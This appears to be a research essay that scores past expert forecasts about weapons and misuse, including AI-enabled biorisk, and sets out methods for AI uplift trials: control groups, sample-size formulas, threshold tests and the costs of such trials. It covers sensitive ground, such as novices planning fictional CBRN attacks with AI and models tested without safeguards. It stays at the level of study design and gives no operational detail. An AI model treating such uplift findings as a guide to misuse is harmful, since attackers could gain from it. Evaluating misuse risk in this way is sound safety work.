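After the forecasters saw the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since they made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with bad advice. A new trial of the same size could not distinguish 7% from the control group's 6.6%, but a success rate of 25% with AI would show that the forecasters had gone from overestimating AI's help to underestimating it.

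## What separated sound judgements from mistaken ones

The table compares thirteen judgements about weapons and misuse, made between 1967 and 2025.

| Claim | Date | Method | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small team can design a nuclear bomb from public sources (Livermore) | 1967 | Experiment with three physicists | The laboratory called the design workable; most of its evaluation is secret | Probably borne out |
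| The Soviet Union supplied toxins for attacks in South-East Asia (US government) | 1981 | Refugees' reports and samples | The "yellow rain" was bee droppings | Overblown |
| Bad meat plausibly caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths (Meselson) | 1988 | Review of a Soviet account | A field study traced the anthrax to a military site | Complacent |
| Ethnic weapons could exist in five to ten years (BMA) | 1997, 1999 | Analogy with medicine, then a panel | Later experts found the main obstacles still in place | Overblown |
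| Hafnium could lead to a new class of bomb (Collins, DARPA) | 1999–2004 | One laboratory's experiments | Independent teams found no effect | Overblown |
| A hafnium bomb would fizzle (JASON) | 1999 | Panel review of the physics | Later experiments and calculations agreed | Borne out |
| Terrorists will launch large cyberattacks within two years (most professionals surveyed) | 2002 | Survey | No recorded case by the end of 2004 | Overblown |
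| No country would risk using cyberweapons against an opponent's economy (Lewis) | 2002 | Historical comparison | NotPetya, 2017 | Complacent |
| A major biological terrorist attack has a 33% chance within ten years (Lugar's experts, on average) | 2005 | Survey of 85 chosen experts | No such attack | Undecided |
| A terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction is more likely than not by the end of 2013 (US commission) | 2008 | Interviews and debate | No mass-casualty attack | Overblown, if read as a warning of mass casualties |
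| Chatbots do not increase the risk of biological attacks (RAND) | 2024 | Trial of written plans | People planned much better with later models | Looks complacent |
| AI will bring more attacks on systems without security fixes (NCSC) | 2025 | Intelligence assessment | AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026 | Borne out |
| 27% of novices will complete laboratory tasks with AI, and 12% without it (77 forecasters) | 2025 | Survey | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Overblown |

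### The question and the test

The experts judged better when the answer didn't depend on other people's choices. JASON had to say whether known physics allowed a hafnium explosion, and Livermore whether a design on paper would work. Lewis, however, misjudged what governments would risk, and the professionals surveyed in 2002 misjudged what terrorists would do. Some scientific questions also depend partly on people. The BMA's forecast concerned genes, but its date depended on how soon somebody would solve the problems of delivery and testing.

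Analysts can often separate the physical part of a question from the rest. Weinberger suggests that officials worried about General Keegan's Soviet beam weapon should have asked which breakthroughs it required and how likely experts thought those breakthroughs were. Critics pointed out at the time that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have made an advance in basic science unknown to scientists everywhere else. Judgements about people can be sound too, if they rest on good evidence. Lawson based his doubts about social collapse on records of how people had behaved in earlier disasters.

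Independent tests were the best protection against error, but only if officials acted on them. DARPA set up its panel on hafnium production more than a year after the first Argonne experiment found no effect. Outsiders could not test the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk until 1992, whereas laboratories in several countries could examine yellow rain. A weak test can also mislead, as RAND's small trial of written plans did.

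### Interests and evidence

Many of the people who issued warnings also wanted a change of policy or more money. The BMA wanted inspections, Panetta wanted a cybersecurity law, and Keegan's claims suited officials seeking bigger budgets. Booker and colleagues describe Lugar's survey as a political effort to draw attention to the spread of weapons. CBS News reported that almost four-fifths of his experts thought their country spent too little on preventing it, and that more than half wanted to raise the budget by at least 50%. Wanting more money for prevention may have pushed their estimates up, or they may have wanted more money because they thought an attack was likely.

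Knowing who gains from a judgement is not enough to predict how accurate it will be. The NCSC has an interest in public concern about cyberattacks, yet its forecast about systems without security fixes was right. The Defense Department paid for the 2018 study of synthetic biology, which ranked some of the most frightening ideas low. AI companies helped pay for the 2025 laboratory trial and had reason to welcome its result, but the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

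A more serious problem was that the party making a claim also controlled what evidence outsiders could see. The Soviet government, which was hiding a real weapons programme, held the hospital records from Sverdlovsk and gave a false account of the deaths. American officials could not support their accusation about yellow rain and withheld evidence that weakened it. Secret evidence was sometimes right, as when American intelligence agencies suspected Compound 19, but outsiders had no way to tell the good evidence from the bad. AI companies have similar control today over unreleased models and versions without safeguards.

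### Dates and probabilities

Three of the six overblown judgements in the table named a deadline. Nobody can prove a vague warning wrong, so scoring forecasts afterwards puts precise forecasters at a disadvantage. The count therefore does not show that naming a deadline makes a forecast worse.

Forecasts can be scored more fairly when they include a probability. Lugar's experts gave both dates and probabilities, so Booker and colleagues could calculate how well each estimate fitted the record. The NCSC's fixed probability words also make its forecasts fairer to score. The agency published a new assessment after sixteen months, before the first one's two-year period had ended.

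### How well experts forecast technology

Larger collections of forecasts give a better idea of how often experts are right. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions for about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten US Army scientists scored each prediction they felt qualified to judge from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Scores averaged 0.76 overall, 0.87 for information technology, such as sensors and communications, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical technology.

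Kott and Perconti scored forecasts generously, counting a technology as available if any developed country had successfully tested a complete system, sold it or used it experimentally. An earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which they cite, required a technology to arrive close to the predicted year and found only 14% of long-term forecasts successful. Kott and Perconti also left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. Their study could therefore reveal overblown forecasts but hardly any complacent ones. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) told a NATO audience that such forecasts were "76% or better", but that figure does not measure how often unpredicted technologies appeared.

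A 2022 tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

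The participants overestimated progress in clean energy and underestimated progress in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results AI achieved on four tests, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term catastrophes, so it is not yet useful for deciding whose views on those catastrophes to believe.

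### A threshold passed years early

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records about a more specific danger. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory research.

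The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments. If the risk stayed the same every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio to compare AI with five teams of virologists, and found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team in April 2025. This was only months after the survey and at least five years earlier than the median participant expected.

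The experts also considered a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, and their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their leading models closed and prevented users from getting around safeguards, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the precautions would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

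The experts gave similar estimates for a model that passed a written test (1.5%) and one that enabled half of non-experts to do the practical work (1.25%). This suggests that they expected a model that did well on the test to be very useful in a laboratory. The novices in the 2025 trial could use o3 itself, but very few of them completed the core tasks.

Later forecasters seem to have given the test less weight. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after o3 had passed the threshold, and that panel's median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, compared with the earlier panel's 1.5%. The studies are not fully comparable, because Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and superforecasters made up a larger share of their panel.

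### Underrated models, overrated effects

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what AI had achieved. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that developments the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

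The largest error was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, but predicted that models would score only 32% by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

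Forecasts for a single year were sometimes much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual score of 40.7%. However, the median forecast for Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, was 20 percentage points too low. Of the benchmarks compared, Cybench is the most closely related to misuse.

Most of Todd's examples concern what a model can do alone, so these results are compatible with the laboratory trial, where experts expected too much. In the trial, a beginner had to ask the right question, notice mistakes in the answer and carry out the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* points out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask.

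Suppose forecasters expect a model to give good advice half the time, and beginners who get good advice to succeed half the time. They will predict a success rate of 25%. If the model gives good advice 80% of the time, but beginners who get it succeed only 10% of the time, the rate will be 8%. The forecasters will have overestimated the success rate even though they underestimated how often the model gives good advice.

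This explains only part of the error in the trial forecasts, since the trial's paper reports that the models often gave bad advice on one task. High scores on written tests had made the models look more useful than they were. Forecasters may also generally expect too much of experiments. The paper cites research showing that they overestimate effects in social science on average.

Superforecasters made some of the least accurate forecasts of AI progress but the most accurate forecasts of the laboratory trial. A habit of expecting little change would explain both results.

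People have overrated some of AI's practical effects, but not all of them. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI would have little effect on total economic output and employment by now, and so far they have been right. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Customers can use much of what a model produces without first learning a manual skill. The same is true of cyberattacks, where AI agents have completed challenges that almost no novice could finish with a chatbot. A forecaster who applied the lesson of the laboratory trial to hacking could easily underestimate the risk.

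### Limits of the comparison

The table has twice as many overblown judgements as complacent ones, but this ratio may not hold for expert panels in general. The cases are well known partly because the claims were dramatic or the mistakes were large. A panel that rejects a bad idea gets much less attention, and many assessments remain classified.

Thirteen cases are too few to show which of the five differences matters most: the type of question, the chance of an independent test, the interests involved, control of the evidence, or the use of dates and probabilities. Even if each had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, more than twice the number of cases. Two of the cases also concern the same hafnium experiment, so they are not fully independent.

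Hindsight makes mistakes look more obvious than they were, and Weinberger acknowledges that it is easy to mock Keegan's claims now. It is fairer to count only the objections that people could have raised at the time. Physicists criticised the first hafnium paper within weeks, so officials had good reason for doubt before they spent much money. In 1988, by contrast, Meselson could not get the facts that later disproved the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk.

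Secret programmes can make a complacent judgement look sound for years. Thirteen years passed between the deaths at Sverdlovsk and Yeltsin's public admission. Some warnings that now look overblown may also prove right if a government opens its archives.

A warning may also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose the chance of an attack is 60%, and a warning leads a government to adopt defences that reduce it to 10%. The attack will probably not happen, and the accurate warning will look overblown. Analysts can at least check whether anyone followed the advice. Governments never adopted the inspections the BMA wanted, but the emergency repairs to PHP in October 2026 may well have prevented widespread attacks.

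Williams and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking for estimates with and without precautions. A later analyst can check which precautions governments and companies took, then score the matching estimate. The White House policy of November 2026 only partly meets their condition on DNA screening, because it applies to recipients of federal life-science funding and not to all buyers.

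## Methods that make uplift studies more reliable

Scoring a forecast about AI misuse requires sound evidence of what people can do with AI, and much of that evidence comes from uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the revised report of their interviews with 16 practitioners, groups the difficulties of these studies under nine headings. Recruiting suitable people is hard in any randomized trial, but in uplift studies the AI model can also change during the experiment, and members of the control group can often use the same model at home.

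The practitioners had experience with uplift studies, but ten of them had worked on only one, and only one practitioner came from an AI company. The field is also small. Researchers from the 2025 laboratory trial helped write both the interview study and a proposed reporting standard, so agreement among these works is weaker support than it seems.

### Deciding what to compare

Planning starts with a threat model, which states who might attack, with what skills and through which stages. Without one, researchers may test whatever is convenient, and readers may assume the result applies to AI and weapons in general. One practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on routes nobody studied. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, developers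 should name the type of attacker and weapon each test concerns, state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and say when they chose those scores.

What "uplift" means depends on what the control group can use. Internet access no longer excludes AI, because search engines show AI summaries and AI writes some of the pages they find. Researchers can limit the control group to the kind of online resources that existed in 2023, which shows how much AI adds altogether. Or they can let the control group use AI models that are already public, which shows how much one more model would add.

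A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to compare it with the previous model, but relying on that comparison alone leads to what one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose five successive models each raise novices' success rate by two percentage points, taking it from 5% to 15%. Detecting the first increase would take about 2,200 people in each group, so developers running smaller studies could each truthfully report no significant uplift over the previous model while the success rate tripled. Detecting the full increase, by comparing the fifth model with the old internet, would take only about 140 people per group.

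Some members of the control group may use AI in ways the rules forbid. A practitioner expected more cheating than in drug trials, where the control group usually has no way to get the drug. If AI raises success from 5% to 20%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's rate rises to 8%. The trial then needs about 127 people in each group instead of 72 to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Practitioners suggest restricted laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end for people who admit to cheating. Bonuses for success make volunteers try as hard as a determined attacker might, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

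*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) recommends that the main analysis count all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they broke the rules. Removing those who cheated would undo the random assignment, because they may differ from those who didn't.

### Choosing and training participants

Since researchers can't recruit terrorists, they have to decide which of an attacker's characteristics matter and find volunteers who share them. Choosing volunteers for convenience can make the results misleading. McCaslin and colleagues note that AI company employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know more about the subject.

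Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for volunteers in their study. For most of the tasks, volunteers needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). More than 2,000 people registered, and 527 ended up in the study. The knowledge limits make it clear whom the result covers, but they exclude graduates, who may gain more from AI than novices do.

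The result also depends on how well the volunteers use AI. One practitioner predicted that a person who had never used it would gain little, but might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with a model today with how well they would do after a few more years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well practiced users would do, because the model may stay in use for years. Training the volunteers helps a study estimate this. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the control group the same training, since lessons in using AI for biology may also teach some biology.

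Good elicitation also requires an interface that people find easy to use and, if the aim is to measure the model's full ability, a model that doesn't refuse. The model should stay the same throughout the trial. While one team was planning a cyber study, the model it meant to use began refusing more requests, apparently after an unannounced update. If an update reaches everyone at once, the two groups remain comparable, but the trial measures the average effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some participants, the comparison between the groups also becomes doubtful. Researchers can avoid both problems if the company guarantees them a fixed version until the trial ends.

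### Harmless tasks and stages

A harmless stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real work. Many specialists McCaslin and colleagues interviewed thought written plans were highly dubious substitutes for a real threat. Hands-on tasks are closer to a real threat, but a laboratory can seldom stock equipment for every method a participant might choose. Researchers must also choose between giving participants a whole project with few instructions and studying one step in detail.

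A pilot study helps with these choices by revealing unclear instructions and tasks that are much too hard. It also gives a first estimate of how many people succeed without AI, which the planners of the 2025 laboratory trial greatly overestimated. Practitioners also recommend asking experts, before any results exist, how well the task represents the real one, so that critics can't decide it was unrealistic only after seeing a result they dislike.

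Measuring each stage as well as the final result shows where people get stuck, which is especially useful when almost nobody finishes. But with 20 independent measures and no real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Researchers should therefore choose one main outcome in advance and treat the others as clues.

Researchers should also fix the list of stages in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group in the 2025 trial was ahead on 16 of 17 measures, while the trial's paper lists 22 steps. Either list may be reasonable, but researchers who choose between lists after seeing the data could make the same result look stronger or weaker.

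### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends on how often people succeed without AI, how large an effect the researchers want to detect, and how much risk of error they accept. If p is the success rate without AI and q is the rate with it, a common approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = (a + b)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

For a test at the 5% significance level, a is 1.96. For 80% statistical power, b is 0.84. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial needs

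(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

people in each group. The May 2026 guidelines propose a 0.5% level for new claims about the effects of AI, which raises a to 2.81.

| Success rate with AI, if 5% succeed without it | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 20% | 72 | 120 |

The required number of participants falls quickly as the effect grows, because the formula divides by the square of the difference in success rates. A trial with about 75 people per group can detect a rise from 5% to 20% but will probably miss a rise from 5% to 10%. When success is this rare, more exact methods require somewhat larger groups.

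Researchers need fewer participants if they give each one a score instead of a pass or fail. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. That takes about 100 to 175 people per group at the 5% significance level. Finding out whether AI helps one kind of person more than another takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect.

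Several small trials can also replace a large one. Six trials with 72 people in each group have as many participants as one with 432 in each group. Analysts can combine trials that used similar tasks, measures and control groups, so practitioners want shared libraries of tasks, which would also save each team from designing its own.

### Is the stricter test right for safety?

*Principles and Guidelines* gives good reasons for the 0.5% level. Early studies in a new field set precedents, and researchers make many choices that can favour a striking result. In the social and behavioural sciences, only about half of published claims held up when other researchers tested them with new data. The hafnium affair showed the risk of officials acting on a claim before anyone has repeated the experiment. The guidelines allow less strict levels for direct replications and for preregistered trials with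 more than 1,000 people per group.

But a stricter test misses more real effects unless the trial includes more people. With 430 people per group, the chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% is 80% at the 5% significance level but only about 50% at the 0.5% level. In a study of misuse, a missed effect may do much more harm than a false alarm, which only leads a company to add unnecessary safeguards.

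A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI doubles novices' success from 5% to 10%, and that otherwise it makes no difference. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed effect 10. The chance of a false alarm is half the significance level, since only half of all chance findings would be in AI's favour. With 430 people per group, the expected costs are:

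- at the 5% level, 0.8 × 0.025 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.42
- at the 0.5% level, 0.8 × 0.0025 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.00

The stricter test leads to more than twice as much expected harm. With these odds, it would be the better choice only if a false alarm were more than three times as harmful as a missed effect. That could be true of a scientific claim that many later studies will build on, but it is unlikely for a precaution that a company can reverse.

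So the 0.5% level suits the claim "AI helps novices" better than it suits the decision to add safeguards. The guidelines allow for this distinction, because they advise researchers to report the exact strength of the evidence and the range of plausible effects instead of labeling results "significant" or "not significant". They also mention equivalence tests, which are more useful for safety. An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out a gain larger than some tolerable size, so a small, inconclusive study fails it and can't be mistaken for evidence of safety. If 5% of people succeed with or without AI, a trial with about 300 people per group would have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of five percentage points or more.

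### Forecasts, transcripts and withheld details

Almost any result looks predictable afterwards. If researchers publish forecasts before a trial, readers can see whether the outcome should change anyone's mind. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts for the 2025 trial. Researchers can also register in advance what each possible result would mean for safety. Otherwise, a company could respond to a high score by deciding that the test didn't matter. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe the results that would have led them to a different conclusion, and to say whether they wrote this down beforehand.

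Reviewing participants' conversations with the models after the trial can correct a mistaken explanation of the result. Rodriguez and colleagues did this and found that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, had held back the novices in the 2025 trial. The review takes a lot of reading, and it should include the control group's notes to show which mistakes people make without AI.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the Los Alamos pilot, goes further and argues that seeking statistical power makes no sense for uplift studies. It says regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" decision that depends on one unambiguous answer. This is sensible advice for a study with ten volunteers, but AI companies do make yes-or-no decisions about releases and safeguards. A large trial can show both how people used a model and whether they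 would have done as well without it, while a description of their use shows only the first.

The last step is to publish enough for others to judge the study. One practitioner said that companies' reports often left it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard has 28 criteria in six categories, from the relevance of the threat to the interpretation of the results. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all 28.

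The standard covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies. It also grades the reporting rather than the test itself, so a company could get full marks for an honest account of a poor experiment. That is still useful, because readers could see that the experiment was poor.

When details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Practitioners likewise favour different levels of detail for different audiences. Outsiders would have to trust the body that saw everything, as they have to trust JASON about its classified studies, but the company making the claim would no longer be the only one to see the evidence.

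### Five principles and 33 guidelines

The May 2026 guidelines group most of these methods under five principles. The first four come from a long-established social science framework, and the fifth comes from the open science movement.

| Principle | Question it asks | How an uplift study can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the measure capture the ability that matters? | AI makes answers longer, and graders reward length |
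| Internal validity | Did access to AI cause the difference? | The control group secretly uses AI |
| External validity | To which people, tasks and models does the result apply? | Readers apply a result about students to trained specialists |
| Statistical conclusion validity | How large is the effect, and how sure can anyone be? | The groups are too small |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check the work and repeat it? | Nobody outside knows which version of the model people used |

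The 33 guidelines turn these principles into instructions. Researchers should, for example, measure participants' experience with AI before assigning them to groups, keep graders from knowing which participants had AI, and disclose any support from the company whose model they are testing. Strength on one principle can't make up for weakness on another. Careful randomization makes a trial's result more reliable, but the result won't answer the intended question if the task is badly chosen.

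*Principles and Guidelines* also offers a sentence pattern for testing whether a claim goes too far. For the 2025 laboratory trial, the sentence would read roughly: "Among novices in the Boston area, access to mid-2025 AI models for eight weeks changed the completion rate for three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −9 to +6), compared with access to the internet alone." The claim "AI doesn't help novices make weapons" leaves out the location, the date of the models, the tasks, the comparison, the duration and the uncertainty.

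*Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its guidelines makes studies better. Following them is also a lot of work for a small team. The paper argues against a lighter version on the grounds that the requirements depend on one another, but some of them take almost no effort. Registering a plan, naming one main outcome and reporting the range of plausible effects would have prevented much of the argument over the 2024 studies.

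A few of the guidelines are poorly suited to misuse research because they come from fields with less dangerous subjects. One recommends putting each participant's data and all AI prompts in a public archive. Another suggests offering the control group access to the AI after the study, which would be risky if the model had no safeguards.

### Testing whether a model crosses a threshold

AI companies' safety policies usually require action when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Gupta and colleagues tried to turn such policies into a test with fixed rules. Their 527 participants wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but didn't carry out any part of the plans. One group planned with the internet alone, and another with an AI model. A third group planned without AI on the first day and revised the plans with AI on the second. Experts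 then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and was at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The company then added safeguards, and on a second test the model no longer crossed the threshold.

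Setting the rules first is an improvement because nobody could move the threshold after seeing the scores. Requiring a minimum gain also prevents a very large study from raising an alarm over a trivial one. But the rules make it easy to miss a real effect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a gain in new plans and an independent 80% chance of detecting one in revised plans has only a 64% chance of detecting both. In the biological part, 49 people used AI from the start and 90 planned without it. Even before the correction, a comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation. The finding of no material uplift in biology therefore doesn't rule out a moderate gain.

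The test of revised plans has another flaw. Everyone who revised a plan had AI, so any improvement might have come from the second day of work instead. A comparison group that revised its plans using only the internet would have separated the effect of AI from the effect of extra time.

A threshold test would be more informative if it allowed three results instead of two. Say a company decides that a gain of five percentage points would require new safeguards. A confidence interval from 6 to 14 points would show that the model had crossed the threshold, and one from −3 to 3 would show that it hadn't. An interval from −2 to 9 would leave the question open, and the company would need a rule for that case, such as Anthropic's policy of adding safeguards when it can't rule out the danger.

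### Cost, speed and ethics

Luca Righetti, who helped run the 2025 laboratory trial, drew five lessons from it in an essay for METR. The first is that careful trials take longer than the days or few weeks companies usually leave between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months, separately from releases. Companies would still use quick benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks.

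This plan works only if a company can reverse its decision. If a later trial finds a danger, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. A downloadable model therefore needs stronger evidence before release. Righetti also acknowledges that the plan fails if the danger between trials is too great to accept. Safeguards take months to develop, so companies should build and test them before a trial shows that they need them.

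Even a trial every six months will always describe old models, but some of its findings stay useful for longer. The success rate without AI changes slowly, and knowing it makes a later gain of, say, 15 points much easier to interpret. Practitioners also suggest testing a study's design on AI agents before recruiting people, which could shorten the preparation.

Money is a smaller obstacle than many people assume. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks within months, so the benchmarks soon stop being informative. The trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost almost $11 million, though probably less because many costs are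 fixed.

Righetti thinks the main shortage is of skilled staff, particularly people who can organise a long trial, and that AI companies could share the cost. Adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants are there. But if everyone can use every model, as in 2025, researchers can't tell which one helped, so a company that needs to assess its own model needs a separate group for it.

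The ethical objection to these studies is that they may spread the dangerous abilities they test. Using harmless tasks reduces this risk, and universities already teach the basic laboratory techniques. Ethics boards and outside advisers can also review the plan beforehand. The objection is stronger when participants write attack plans with an unrestricted model, because the plans may be sensitive even if nobody acts on them. Assigning a different biological agent to each task, as OpenAI did in 2024, reduces that danger. If nobody ran these studies, companies would release models without knowing how much they help attackers.

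### The missing trials with experts

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial testing whether AI helps experts. Existing studies of experts look at written plans and answers. This gap is serious because experts have less left to learn and might be the first people AI enables to do something dangerous. Experts are far fewer than novices, but the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a single specialist.

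Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, especially in teams. A novice's task can have a known right answer, but an expert's would often be new research, so researchers would have to decide what counts as success. Work closer to the limits of knowledge is also harder to replace with a harmless version, so it needs stricter oversight.

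A study needs fewer experts if each one works both with and without AI. Suppose the effect is 0.4 standard deviations and people's scores on two similar tasks have a correlation of 0.7. Comparing separate groups would take nearly 200 experts in all, while comparing each expert's two scores would take about 30. The tasks must be equally difficult and the order must be random, unlike in Meta's early cyber study. This design is difficult to use for long laboratory projects, because an expert who has spent weeks on one project brings what he learned to the next. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting designs for expert trials now, since the first attempts will probably need revision.
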